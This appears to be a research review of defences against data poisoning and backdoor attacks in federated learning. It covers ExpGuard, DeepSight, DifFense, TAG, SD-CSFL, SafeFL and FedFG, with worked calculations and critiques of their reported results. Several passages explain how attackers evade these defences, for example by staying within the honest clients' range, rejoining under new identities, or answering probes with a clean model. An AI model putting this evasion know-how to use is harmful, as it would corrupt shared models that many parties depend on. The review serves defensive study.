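The results also show how much a defence's reputation can depend on which attacks its designers test. Cronus lost only 2.1 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its designers' tests. When Roux and colleagues used the class attack on the same dataset, accuracy with Cronus's filter fell from 86.4% to 74.5%. The share of malicious clients was similar, at 48% in the older tests and 45% in the newer ones, but the set-ups differed in other ways.

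The attackers had advantages that real attackers might lack. They saw every honest client's predictions before sending their own, and for the class attack, Roux and colleagues used a separately trained model to work out which classes are alike. The researchers describe this as a way to find the limit of what such an attack could do.

### When accumulation backs the wrong side

ExpGuard's results depend heavily on how it calculates the outlier score. Roux and colleagues also tried the same exponential weights with other aggregation rules, but their figures do not support their claim that ExpGuard made all of these rules significantly more resilient.

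Under the class attack on CIFAR-10, the geometric median reached 78.4% accuracy alone but only 10.7% on average with exponential weights. Adding the weights to Cronus's filter lowered its accuracy from 74.5% to 2.3%. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so at 2.3% the server's model had probably learned the attackers' labels. On CINIC-10, the weights changed each rule's accuracy by less than one point under the same attack.

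Multiplying weights every round compounds differences between clients' scores, even when the scores are wrong. If honest clients receive slightly higher outlier scores than the attackers, the honest clients' weights shrink faster, and after enough rounds the attackers control the average. A rule that ignored earlier rounds would repeat the mistake each round but would not compound it.

A simple calculation shows how small the margin can be. Suppose that all honest clients send one prediction, all attackers send another, and the distance between the two is D. The average then lies b · D from the honest clients and (1 − b) · D from the attackers. The difference between their scores is

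(1 − b) · D − b · D = (1 − 2b) · D

In the ten-client example, D is 1.20 and the difference is 0.96, so an attacker's relative weight falls by 62% per round. When nine of 20 clients are attackers sending the same predictions, the difference is only 0.12, and their combined share takes ten rounds to fall from 45% to 20%.

Disagreement among honest clients narrows the margin further. If their predictions are scattered around the same average as before, their mean distance from the overall average stays the same or grows. Attackers who all send the same prediction avoid this increase.

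### Attackers within the honest range

In the last two rows of the CINIC-10 table, the attackers stayed within the range of honest predictions. ExpGuard's accuracy under the class attack fell from 79.2% to 72.9%. The geometric median also did worse than it had against the open attacks, as did Cronus's filter under the loss attack. Plain averaging did much better than before and beat all three defences.

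The gradient bound explains why plain averaging improves. The error depends on the distance between the honest and malicious clients' average predictions, and attackers who stay within the honest range have to keep that distance small. Each attacker does less harm but is harder to tell apart from honest clients, so a defence may reduce honest clients' weights by mistake.

Refining the distance measure cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose that 11 honest clients classify a picture of a cat. Eight give "cat" a probability of 0.95, while three that have seen few cats of this breed give 0.20. Their average is 0.75. Every value from 0.20 to 0.95 is a mixture of honest predictions, so a test that accepts all such mixtures must accept nine more clients anywhere in that range. Those nine can move the average for all 20 clients to anything from 0.50 to 0.84.

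Honest clients make mistakes, and some of these mixtures are harmful because they give those mistakes more weight than they have in the honest average. If the server narrowed the range it accepts, it would start to reject honest clients, beginning with the three at 0.20, who might be the experts on another picture.

ExpGuard favours clients near the average, which can make matters worse. If the nine extra clients all gave "cat" a probability of 0.50, they would be closer to the average than any honest client, and ExpGuard would increase their share.

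An attacker has more room when honest clients disagree more. Less accurate models probably disagree more, so we would expect ExpGuard to lose more accuracy on harder datasets, and it does. The next table gives ExpGuard's lowest accuracy against the loss and class attacks, first in their open form and then within the honest range. Clothing1M is a collection of a million clothing photographs.

| Dataset | All clients honest, plain averaging | Open attacks | Attacks within honest range |
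|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 85.4% | 83.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 80.2% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Clothing1M | 69.0% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 57.2% | 46.4% |

The loss in the last column relative to honest clients rises from 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 20.4 on CIFAR-100. The four datasets differ in too many ways to establish the cause. The Clothing1M figures should be read with care because Roux and colleagues' appendix appears to swap the headings for Clothing1M and CIFAR-10, and one row for the attacks within the honest range repeats the row above it. In the remaining row, plain averaging reaches 63.4%, nearly six points more than ExpGuard.

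A server should therefore use plain averaging if it knows that its attackers will always stay within the honest range. But it can't know this, and attackers who knew that it used plain averaging would have no reason to stay within that range. Roux and colleagues argue for judging each defence by its worst result. On CINIC-10, the worst result is 72.9% for ExpGuard, about 66% for the geometric median and for Cronus, and 45.9% for plain averaging.

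By this standard ExpGuard is clearly the best of the four, but 72.9% is only the worst result among the attacks tested. Those attacks were designed to mislead a system that shares predictions and to stay close to the honest clients, but not specifically to exploit ExpGuard's memory of past rounds. An attack designed to exploit that memory might do more damage.

### Similar data and an honest majority

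All of these experiments used IID data, with no skew between clients. Roux and colleagues chose this setting because differences between clients' data cause serious problems even without attackers. It is also the most favourable setting for ExpGuard, because honest clients with similar data make similar predictions. The error bound proved for Cronus favours this setting too, because it grows with the variation among honest predictions.

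Label skew should worsen both of ExpGuard's weaknesses. Honest clients would get higher outlier scores, and attackers could hide within a wider range of honest behaviour. No published test of ExpGuard measures how large these effects are.

*FedEMA-Distill* provides some encouraging evidence for a simpler defence, in which the server takes the median of each logit across clients. With strongly skewed CIFAR-10 data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1) and a quarter of the clients malicious, the system reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 80.4% in the main accuracy test. But ExpGuard was tested with a much larger malicious share, nine in 20, so this result is little evidence of how well the median would work in those tests.

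ExpGuard also needs most clients to be honest. The difference between the two groups' scores is proportional to 1 − 2b, the same factor as in the payment scheme of Witt and colleagues, so it changes sign when attackers become a majority. With 12 attackers out of 20 in the cat example, the honest clients' combined share would fall from 40% to about 6% in ten rounds, while plain averaging would keep it at 40%.

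The server must also recognise each client from one round to the next. Roux and colleagues assume that clients cannot change identity. This is reasonable for a group of hospitals with contracts, but less so for an app that anyone can install, because a client with a low weight could rejoin under a new name and start again with full weight.

Finally, the server needs suitable public inputs. For CIFAR-10, Roux and colleagues got good results with 100,000 unlabelled photographs from another dataset, STL-10. For CIFAR-100 they tried two outside collections, one of them a reduced version of ImageNet, but neither gave good accuracy, probably because the images were too different from the clients' own. They ended up using the same images as both private and public data, which a server without access to its clients' data could not do, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

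## DeepSight and differential testing: inputs chosen to expose backdoors

The attackers in the ExpGuard tests wanted the model to misclassify ordinary pictures, so their models' predictions on such pictures had to differ from those of honest clients' models. A backdoor attacker wants the model to misclassify only inputs that contain the trigger, and has no reason to change any other prediction.

Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, define a successful backdoor by two conditions. If C is the class the attacker wants, then after the attack

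- the global model's output is C for every input that contains the trigger
- its output for every other input is the same as before the attack.

The second condition protects the attacker, since a fall in ordinary accuracy could alert the server.

### Why agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough

Suppose the trigger is a white square in the corner of a picture, and the attacker wants the model to classify any picture with that square as "dog".

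| Picture | Global model (cat, dog) | Backdoored client (cat, dog) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0 |
| Cat with a white square | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.99 | 2.22 |

If the server's probe inputs are all ordinary pictures, its tests cover only the first two rows. The average divergence is zero, and adding more ordinary pictures would not change that, so perfect agreement on ordinary inputs cannot rule out a backdoor.

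Random noise is very unlikely to contain the trigger. In greyscale pictures with 256 levels, the chance that random pixels form an exact 4 × 4 white square in a given place is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. Some triggers occur naturally, but rarely. In *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022) used green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of striped walls as triggers. They found 63 such pictures in CIFAR-10, about one in 1,000. A client that misclassified all of them would still agree with an honest client on 99.9% of the dataset.

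The danger is greatest when clients send parameters, as in FedRAD, because the parameters carry the backdoor into the global model. If a client sends only predictions, and these match an honest client's on every probe input, the server trains on the same labels an honest client would have sent and cannot learn the backdoor from them. To plant the backdoor, the attacker would have to change some predictions, for instance on probe pictures that contain a green car.

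*When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests defences on three network traffic datasets. None of the defences reduced the attack success rate against strong triggers, which stayed at about 95%. Using knowledge of the trigger suppressed the backdoor, but scoring the models' internal representations did not.

A server rarely has that knowledge. But real backdoors seldom meet the second condition exactly, because training a model to respond to a trigger tends to change its other outputs slightly. The defences below look for these side effects or search for inputs that make them larger.

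### Division Differences

DeepSight's server has no data, so it runs the models on random inputs. Rieger and colleagues reason that training on many examples labelled "dog" makes a client's model give "dog" a slightly higher probability on every input, even noise. A backdoor attacker needs many examples with the target label for the backdoor to survive averaging.

For each client k and class y, the server calculates the Division Difference, or DDif:

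DDif_k(y) = (1/N) Σ_s P_k(y | s) / P_G(y | s)

P_k is the client's probability for the class, P_G is the global model's, and s runs over N = 20,000 random inputs. A value of 1 means local training left the class's probability unchanged on average. This gives one number per class, whereas KL divergence gives a single number for all classes.

Here is the calculation for two noise inputs.

| Input | Global model (cat, dog) | Client (cat, dog) | Ratios (cat, dog) |
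|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.67, 1.50 |
| Second | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.96, 5.00 |
| Average | | | 0.81, 3.25 |

The client's model has become more likely to answer "dog". Although the probability rose by only four percentage points on the second input, that input contributes most of the 3.25 because the global model's probability was so small. A few such inputs can dominate the average, which may be one reason DeepSight repeats the calculation with three separate sets of random inputs.

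DeepSight uses the ratios only to find clients with similar training data. It does not treat a high ratio as evidence of an attack, because an honest client with many dog pictures would also have a high ratio for "dog".

### Grouping clients before judging them

Two further measures come from the parameters of the model's output layer, where each class has its own set of weights and a bias. The server adds up the absolute changes in these for each class to get the class's update energy, E(y), and then calculates

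C(y) = E(y)² / Σ_j E(j)²

C(y), which Rieger and colleagues call the normalised update energy, roughly estimates how common each label was in the client's training data. An attacker cannot disguise its labels by multiplying the whole update by a constant, because this does not change C(y).

The other measure counts the classes whose normalised energy exceeds a fraction of the client's highest value. The fraction is 1% or 1/P, whichever is larger, where P is the number of classes. DeepSight flags a client if its count is at most half the median count.

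With ten classes, the fraction is 10%. Suppose an attacker's energy is 10 for "dog" and 2 for each of the other nine classes. The squared energy of each other class is 4% of the highest value, so only "dog" exceeds 10% and the count is 1. If the median client has a count of 10, the limit is 5 and DeepSight flags the attacker. It would also flag an honest client whose data covered only three classes, but an honest client with an unusual but broad mix of classes would pass.

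DeepSight combines the flag with clustering. It groups the clients three times by their DDifs, once by their normalised energies and once by the direction of their changes to the output-layer biases. Each grouping uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. Two clients have a distance of 0 if a grouping puts them together and 1 if it separates them. DeepSight averages the three DDif distances, averages the result with the other two distances, and runs HDBSCAN again on these final averages. For example, if the bias and energy groupings put two clients together but only one of the three DDif groupings does, their distance is (0 + 0 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.22.

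The server then rejects every client in a group if at least a third of the group has been flagged. In a group of four, one mistaken flag would not remove anyone, but two would remove all four clients.

Rieger and colleagues chose this design because rejecting outliers removes honest clients with unusual data, and can even remove honest clients in general while keeping the attackers. Honest text-prediction models vary widely because people write about many different things, while models trained on the same backdoor resemble one another. When the researchers used DDifs to keep the main cluster and reject the rest, they caught none of the malicious text models, because those models formed the main cluster.

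Finally, DeepSight scales down any remaining update that is longer than the median. Training heavily on the backdoor makes the client's range of labels look narrow, so an attacker might train lightly and then scale up the update to strengthen the weak backdoor. The limit on length is meant to prevent this.

### The original results

In the main text-prediction test, ten malicious clients out of 100 tried to teach a model to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria tastes". The attack success rate was 100% without a defence and 0% with DeepSight, which removed all ten attackers and no honest clients. The result was the same when attackers tried to make a network-intrusion detector miss traffic from Mirai, malware that infects household devices.

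The next table gives the attack success rate when attackers tried to hide several phases of a Mirai attack at once. The figures are averages across nine device types after ten rounds.

| Phases hidden | No defence | Clipping only | Filtering only | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
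| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

The dilemma seems real here. Filtering stops simple backdoors and does little against complicated ones, which are harder to plant and which clipping weakens.

The evidence for comparing predictions is much weaker. Rieger and colleagues tested the parts of DeepSight separately in 20 settings. Grouping by DDifs alone found no malicious models in four of them, including one where the attacker trained its model to keep its DDifs close to those of honest clients. Grouping by normalised energies alone found every malicious model in all 20. The researchers don't report false rejection rates for the separate parts, so DDifs may have helped to avoid rejecting honest clients, but the results don't show that DDifs were needed to catch attackers.

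On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients malicious, DeepSight cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. This reduction came from clipping. The filter had removed no attackers, since 80% of the models that passed it were honest, the same share as before filtering.

### Later comparisons

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSight against five attacks on CIFAR-10. The attackers controlled 10% of the clients, and the server chose ten clients at random in each round. The attacks lasted 300 rounds. Two of the attacks, A3FL and IBA, use optimisation to design the trigger instead of using a fixed pattern.

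| Attack | Malicious updates found | Attack success rate, DeepSight | Attack success rate, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 10.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Pattern split between attackers | 16.6% | 24.3% | 37.8% |
| Rare natural inputs | 7.7% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| A3FL | 2.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| IBA | 1.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

DeepSight helped against only one of the five attacks. The attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 examples, or 31%, and Rieger and colleagues had estimated that a strong attack needs at least 20%, so light training on the backdoor does not explain this result. Clipping did not protect the model either. Many of the original tests lasted only about ten rounds, while these ran for 300, which gave small contributions much longer to add up.

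DeepSight did far better on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, where it found 93.7% of malicious updates in three of the attacks but 31.4% for IBA. The larger number of classes may partly explain the better results. With only 10 classes, the count can only run from 1 to 10, which makes it a crude measure of how varied a client's data are, especially when honest clients also have skewed data.

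Honest clients also fared worse than in the original tests. In rounds without attackers, DeepSight had a false rejection rate of 25.6%.

In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested 13 defences in a system without a server, where each client checks the models it receives from its neighbours. Five defences were made for such systems, and the researchers adapted the other eight, including DeepSight, from federated learning with a central server. With 15% of clients malicious, the attack success rate against DeepSight averaged 45.0% over three attacks and two image datasets, compared with 34.1% for the best defence and 68.5% for the worst. For the IBA attack on CIFAR-10 with similar data at each client, DeepSight had the lowest rate of all 13 defences, but it was still 67.7%. A client with ten neighbours has few models to group, so this setting is harder than the one DeepSight was designed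 for. However, in a test with a central server and movement data from smartphones, Bouchiha and colleagues again found that a backdoor persisted despite DeepSight.

Some reports of DeepSight's failure are unreliable. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for the 3DFed attack contains a mistake in its version of DeepSight that makes the defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. Their own results do not depend on that code and are a better guide to how well DeepSight works against attacks developed since 2022.

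### Searching for inputs that divide the clients

Random inputs reveal a backdoor only if its side effects are widespread. Differential testing, a software engineering method, instead searches for inputs on which similar programs behave differently. Kim and colleagues applied it to federated learning in a defence called DifFense.

The server starts with a few real images, 20 in most of the tests, and handles each class separately. It

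1. runs every client's model on the images and averages each client's predictions
2. reduces these averages to two dimensions and divides the clients into two groups
3. changes the pixels slightly in the direction that moves the centres of the two groups further apart
4. repeats this 20 times.

Clients in the larger group get a score based on how spread out that group is, while clients in the smaller group get the distance between the two groups' centres. The server averages each client's scores over the classes and rejects outliers. Kim and colleagues expected poisoning to create deeper differences between models than ordinary variation in data does. In their examples, a backdoored model gave the attacker's target class an unusually high probability on the altered images.

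The DifFense experiments used CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them active in each round, and mildly skewed data (α = 0.9). With unusual cars as the trigger and one attacker, the attack success rate averaged 0.4% over training under DifFense, compared with 14.9% under plain averaging. With three attackers, the rates were 1.9% and 24.8%. DifFense missed no attackers, and its false rejection rate stayed below 7%.

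These averages probably vary a good deal between runs. Two tests that appear to have the same settings, with one attacker and 20 images from all ten classes, gave 0.4% and 5.3%.

The outlier test has a stranger property. Suppose the server uses images from one class, and m of the K clients fall into the smaller group. Let a be the larger group's score and b the smaller group's. The median score is a, so clients in the smaller group are |b − a| away from it. The server divides this by a measure of spread, which in this case equals (m/K) · |b − a|. The result is

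|b − a| / ( (m/K) · |b − a| ) = K/m

The distance between the groups, which the search is designed to increase, cancels out. The server rejects clients with a result above 3, so it rejects the smaller group whenever that group contains three or fewer of the ten clients, even if the groups barely disagree. Four attackers in a group of their own would pass.

The same thing happens with several classes if the same clients split off each time. The only client that specializes in dogs would get a result of 10 and be rejected. If different honest clients split off for different classes, averaging protects them. This may be why the false rejection rate fell from 8.9% with images from one class to 4.4% with images from ten.

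Kim and colleagues write that the server needs only the clients' predictions, so the method could work even if encryption hides the clients' parameters. But step 3 requires the gradient of the distance with respect to each pixel. A server with the parameters can calculate this gradient directly. Without them, it could change one pixel value at a time and measure how the predictions change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 20 images and 20 steps would take about 1.2 million predictions from each client in every round. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they would avoid this many predictions.

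A malicious client that answers the server's queries itself could answer with a clean model and submit a backdoored one for averaging. The test is meaningful only if the server can be sure that the model it queries is the one it will use. The test also needs real images to start from, unlike methods that generate their own probe inputs.

### Trusted Aggregation

*Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, Cheng and Li, 2024) estimates how much honest training could be expected to change a model's outputs. The server trains the global model on its own small, clean set of images, as in FLTrust. These images need correct labels because the server trains a classifier on them. TAG then compares the resulting logits with each client's, whereas FLTrust compares parameter changes.

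The server runs the old global model, its own trained model and every client's model on the clean images. For each class, it measures how far each new model's distribution of logits has moved from the old model's, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old model's logits for "dog" are below 2 but only 10% of a new model's are, the gap at that point is 0.2.

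Each model's score is its largest distance for any class. The server multiplies its own model's score by a constant, normally 2, and excludes clients that score higher than the result. If its own model scores 0.15, the limit is 0.30, so the server keeps a client that scores 0.25 and excludes one that scores 0.45. The limit fluctuates from round to round, which would sometimes let an attacker through, so TAG smooths it over time.

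The clean images don't contain the trigger, so TAG relies on the attacker's training to have shifted the logits for the target class, even where the model's top answer stays the same. An attacker that could avoid this shift would pass, just as the backdoored client in the first table would.

Lavond and colleagues tested TAG on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, with the same attackers present in every round from the start. TAG prevented the backdoor even when 40% of the updates were malicious, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The median, a trimmed average and FLTrust all failed. Like TAG, FLTrust had clean labelled data, so its failure is good evidence that comparing outputs can reveal backdoors that are hard to detect from the direction of an update.

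In the main tests, however, every client had almost the same mix of classes. Lavond and colleagues report that TAG also worked with moderately skewed data (α = 1). But the logits of an honest client with a very unusual mix could move much further than those of the server's own model.

Raising the constant would allow such clients larger distances, but raising it too far can stop the limit from excluding anyone, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance cannot exceed 1. With a constant of 2, a server whose own model scored 0.5 would set a limit of 1 before smoothing and exclude nobody. Lavond and colleagues used 1.1 instead of 2 for STL-10, so the right value depends on the task. A server that does not know which clients are malicious has no direct way to check its choice.

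## SD-CSFL, SafeFL and FedFG: making probe inputs when the server has no data

TAG and DifFense start from real images, which a server may not have. Alharbi (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, points out that even unlabelled data can be impractical to collect when the task is ill-defined or very diverse. A server can generate random noise without collecting any data, but FedRAD did far worse against label-flipping clients when it used noise instead of images.

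Three recent defences generate more informative inputs. SD-CSFL gets them from a ready-made image generator, SafeFL from earlier versions of the global model, and FedFG from generators that the clients train.

### Scoring clients by their uncertainty

In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026) made their probe inputs with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. They asked for artistic versions of each class, with exaggerated effects and bold brushstrokes, and refined the descriptions with ChatGPT. They used 14,523 of these pictures for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a dataset of 525 bird species. The server samples the pictures so that each class appears about equally often.

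In each round, the server runs every client's model on the pictures and calculates its average entropy:

s_i = (1/N) Σ_x H( P_i(x) )

A high score means the client's model is uncertain about most pictures. The server ranks the clients by score and flags a share δ of them, half from each end of the ranking. It then averages the remaining clients' models.

Suppose that seven honest clients score 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.61, and three attackers score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Alharbi and colleagues set δ to 0.60, so the limits are the 30th and 70th percentiles, which are 0.491 and 0.667 with the usual interpolation. The server keeps the four clients that scored from 0.50 to 0.61. It rejects all three attackers, but also three of the seven honest clients. If all ten clients were honest, it would still reject six.

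Unlike the earlier methods, SD-CSFL compares the entropy of the clients' predictions, not the predictions themselves. A client that gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325, and so does one that gives "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9. The dog expert can therefore disagree with everyone and still pass if its model is about as confident as the others. A label flipper could also pass, because a client that swaps two labels throughout its training data could produce a model that is just as confident as an honest one. The main tests cover two attacks on parameters and three backdoor attacks, but no label flipping.

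Alharbi and colleagues expect these attacks to change the entropy as a side effect. For example, a backdoored model has to learn two conflicting tasks, which should make it less certain about clean pictures.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

Alharbi and colleagues call δ a "false-positive budget" and argue that the share of honest clients flagged in a round will not exceed it, whatever the distribution of the scores. The argument comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

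In the standard version, the server would need scores from clients it knew to be honest. Suppose it had 99 such scores and received one more from another honest client. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. A rule that flags the five lowest and five highest ranks would therefore have exactly a 10% chance of flagging the new client.

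SD-CSFL has no such set of known honest scores. It calculates the percentiles from all the clients' scores, including those of any attackers, and this can break the guarantee. Suppose the three attackers in the example all score 0.51 instead. The limits become 0.491 and 0.513, and the server keeps the three attackers and one honest client. It rejects six of the seven honest clients, or 86%, although the budget is 60%.

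Exchangeability is also hard to maintain after the first round. Honest clients with different data can be exchangeable at the start if the datasets are assigned to them at random. But SD-CSFL sends the new global model only to the clients it has just accepted, while the others keep training their old models. An honest client's score then depends on whether the server accepted it earlier. Alharbi and colleagues also tested a version that sends rejected clients the global model with a little noise added, which should reduce this problem.

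Even where the guarantee holds, it covers honest clients only as a group. With 20 honest clients and δ = 0.10, the server could reject the same two clients in every round without violating the guarantee. Those two would probably be the clients with the most unusual data.

The guarantee also does not limit the share of attackers that the server misses. A server that ignored the scores and flagged each client at random with probability δ would satisfy the same bound on average. SD-CSFL's ability to catch attackers depends on whether their attacks move the entropy away from the middle of the range, which conformal prediction cannot ensure.

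### Results that do not fit the rule

Alharbi and colleagues tested SD-CSFL on 30 clients, with 20%, 40% or 60% of them malicious. They report that it had higher accuracy and lower attack success rates than rival defences, including FedRAD, at all three levels. Real images worked slightly better than generated ones. The table below gives their detection rates on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious and moderately skewed data (α = 0.9). The last column gives the lowest false rejection rate that the percentile rule allows if the server catches the reported share of attackers.

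| δ | Attackers caught | Reported false rejection rate | Lowest rate the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 8% | Not possible |
| 0.60 | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 27% | 56% |

With δ = 0.60, the server has to flag 18 of the 30 clients. If it catches all 12 attackers, it also flags six of the 18 honest clients, or a third of them. With δ = 0.25, it flags only eight clients, so it cannot catch 75% of the attackers, which would be nine. The reported figures must come from a different rule or a different way of counting.

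Alharbi and colleagues write that backdoored models have higher entropy than honest ones, but SD-CSFL's rule can reject only nine clients at the top of the ranking. If 18 of the 30 clients were attackers and all scored higher than the honest clients, the server would keep nine attackers and three honest clients. For SD-CSFL to work as well as reported with 60% attackers, many of them would need unusually low scores.

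### SafeFL: learning examples from past models

An image generator is of little use to a server whose clients classify network traffic. SafeFL, introduced by Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, instead extracts examples from the differences between successive global models. These differences result from training on the clients' real data, so they contain some information about those data.

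1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' parameters with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It averages the largest group and saves each resulting global model.
2. It starts with a set of 100 artificial inputs X and labels Y. It picks a saved model w_t, trains it on X and Y for 15 steps, and measures how far the result is from the model saved 15 rounds later.
3. It adjusts X and Y to reduce that distance, and repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times with different starting rounds.
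4. In every later round, it calculates each client's loss on the finished examples.

Step 3 minimises

‖ train(w_t; X, Y) − w_(t+15) ‖²

The generated examples need to affect training in a similar way to real data, but they don't have to look like it. A client whose model has a high loss on them is then probably not learning what the other clients are learning.

SafeFL needs no outside labels, but it still uses labels, because its loss measures how well predictions match them. The server creates these labels itself, so they reflect what the early global models had learned, including any errors.

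Dou and colleagues tried two ways to use the losses. SafeFL-ML rejects every client whose loss is above the median. SafeFL-CL groups the losses with mean shift, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, and keeps the largest group. SafeFL-CL can therefore keep every client when none stands out.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, 30 of 100 clients attacked in every round. SafeFL-CL classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly under six attacks, including an adaptive one whose designer knew the defence. FLTrust classified 70% to 88% correctly. Under the adaptive attack, the final model reached 80% accuracy with SafeFL-CL, compared with 84% without attackers.

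The false positive and false negative columns in the main table seem to be swapped, since they match the overall accuracy only when switched back. If so, under the adaptive attack SafeFL-CL wrongly rejected 6% of honest clients and missed 3% of attackers.

The results for SafeFL-ML are harder to explain. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it flags half of the clients in every round. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it must flag at least 20 honest ones, so its detection accuracy can't exceed 80%, yet they report 89% to 95%. With no attackers, its accuracy should be about 50%, but they report 94%.

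SafeFL-CL's detection accuracy was also high, at 92% to 99%, when each client had only three of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which is encouraging for clients with skewed data. But if the classes were spread evenly, about 30 clients would have each one, so the test does not show what happens to a client that is the only one with a particular class.

### FedFG: features from the clients' generators

In *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026), the server never receives a complete model. Each client splits its network into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, which turns the features into class scores. The client keeps the extractor, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct private images from changes to it. The server therefore needs artificial features instead of artificial images.

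Each client trains a generator to supply them. The method, flow matching, learns how to move random noise step by step until it resembles real data. For a real feature vector h₁ and random noise h₀, training uses points on the line between them,

h_t = t · h₁ + (1 − t) · h₀

with a little extra noise, where t runs from 0 to 1. The generator receives h_t, t and the image's label, and learns to predict the direction h₁ − h₀. Afterwards, it can start from fresh noise and a chosen label, such as "dog", and follow its predicted directions to a plausible set of dog features.

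The clients send their generators and classifiers to the server, which averages the generators and uses the result to produce features for randomly chosen labels. The server then runs every client's classifier on these features and calculates two scores.

The first measures how much a client's predictions differ from everyone else's. For each pair of clients, the server calculates the Hellinger distance,

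d(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ_y ( √P(y) − √Q(y) )² )

which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no class in common. A client's score is its average distance from all the other clients over all the generated features. The server rejects clients whose score exceeds

median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation.

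In the ten-client example, the client that disagrees about the picture scores 0.69, and the other nine score 0.08 each. Because the nine are identical, the MAD is zero and the limit is barely above 0.08. FedFG therefore rejects the tenth client whether it is an attacker or the dog expert. If the nine were always identical, FedFG would reject the expert even if dogs made up only a tenth of the generated features. Real clients vary more, which raises the limit.

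The second score is a client's accuracy, the share of generated features to which its classifier gives the intended label. The server rejects a client if its accuracy is below 1/(2N) of the sum of all N clients' accuracies. If nine of ten clients are 90% accurate, the tenth needs an accuracy of about 43% to stay. The server then averages the remaining clients' parameters, weighted by accuracy.

Only the distance score is label-free, meaning the server calculates it without using the labels. The accuracy score depends on clients labelling their private data correctly, training their generators honestly and sending those generators unaltered.

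If half the clients sent one set of predictions and the other half sent another, every client would have the same average distance, so only the accuracy score could separate the two groups. Wang and colleagues report that FedFG lost little or no accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, even when half of the clients were malicious. They did not test the scores separately, so it is unclear how much this result depended on the generated labels.

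The main tests used ten clients and a small network, with attacks starting in round 20. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with skewed data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5) and three malicious clients. In GAN-Filter, an earlier defence, the server trains a generator guided by the global model.

| Method | Reversed updates | Inner product manipulation | Fake clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
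| Median of each parameter | 38.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| GAN-Filter | 86.3% | 83.5% | 7.4% |
| FedFG | 89.8% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

In the second attack, malicious clients try to push the average update in the opposite direction to the one that would improve the model. In the third, they pull the global model towards a bad one chosen in advance. FedFG was the most consistent method, but the tests didn't include label flipping, backdoors or attacks designed to exploit FedFG's generator.

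Wang and colleagues also prove that training approaches a point where the gradient is small. They assume that the server identifies exactly the right set of honest clients in almost every round, which is what the defence is supposed to achieve. With their recommended step size, if the server misidentifies this set in a fixed share of rounds, one term in the bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

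### When the probe inputs inherit a fault

A server that makes its probe inputs from what clients send needs good inputs to find the bad clients, but it can't make good inputs until it has excluded those clients. The three defences differ in how exposed they are to this circular problem.

| Score | Source of the inputs | Labels in the score | When clients can corrupt the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
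| SD-CSFL, entropy | Outside image generator | None | Never |
| SafeFL, loss | Early global models | Learned with the inputs | First 25 to 30 rounds |
| FedFG, distance | Clients' averaged generators | None | Every round |
| FedFG, accuracy | Clients' averaged generators | Chosen by the server for the generator | Every round |

SD-CSFL avoids the problem because Stable Diffusion was trained on data from outside the federated system. The model can still poorly represent a class that hardly appeared in its training data, such as a rare disease.

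FedFG is the most exposed to clients manipulating the probe inputs. The server averages all the clients' generators before it has checked any of them, then uses the features this averaged generator produces to decide which clients to trust. It weights each client in this average by its accuracy score from the previous round, even if it rejected that client for disagreeing with the others. A rejected client can therefore still influence the inputs the server uses to judge every client.

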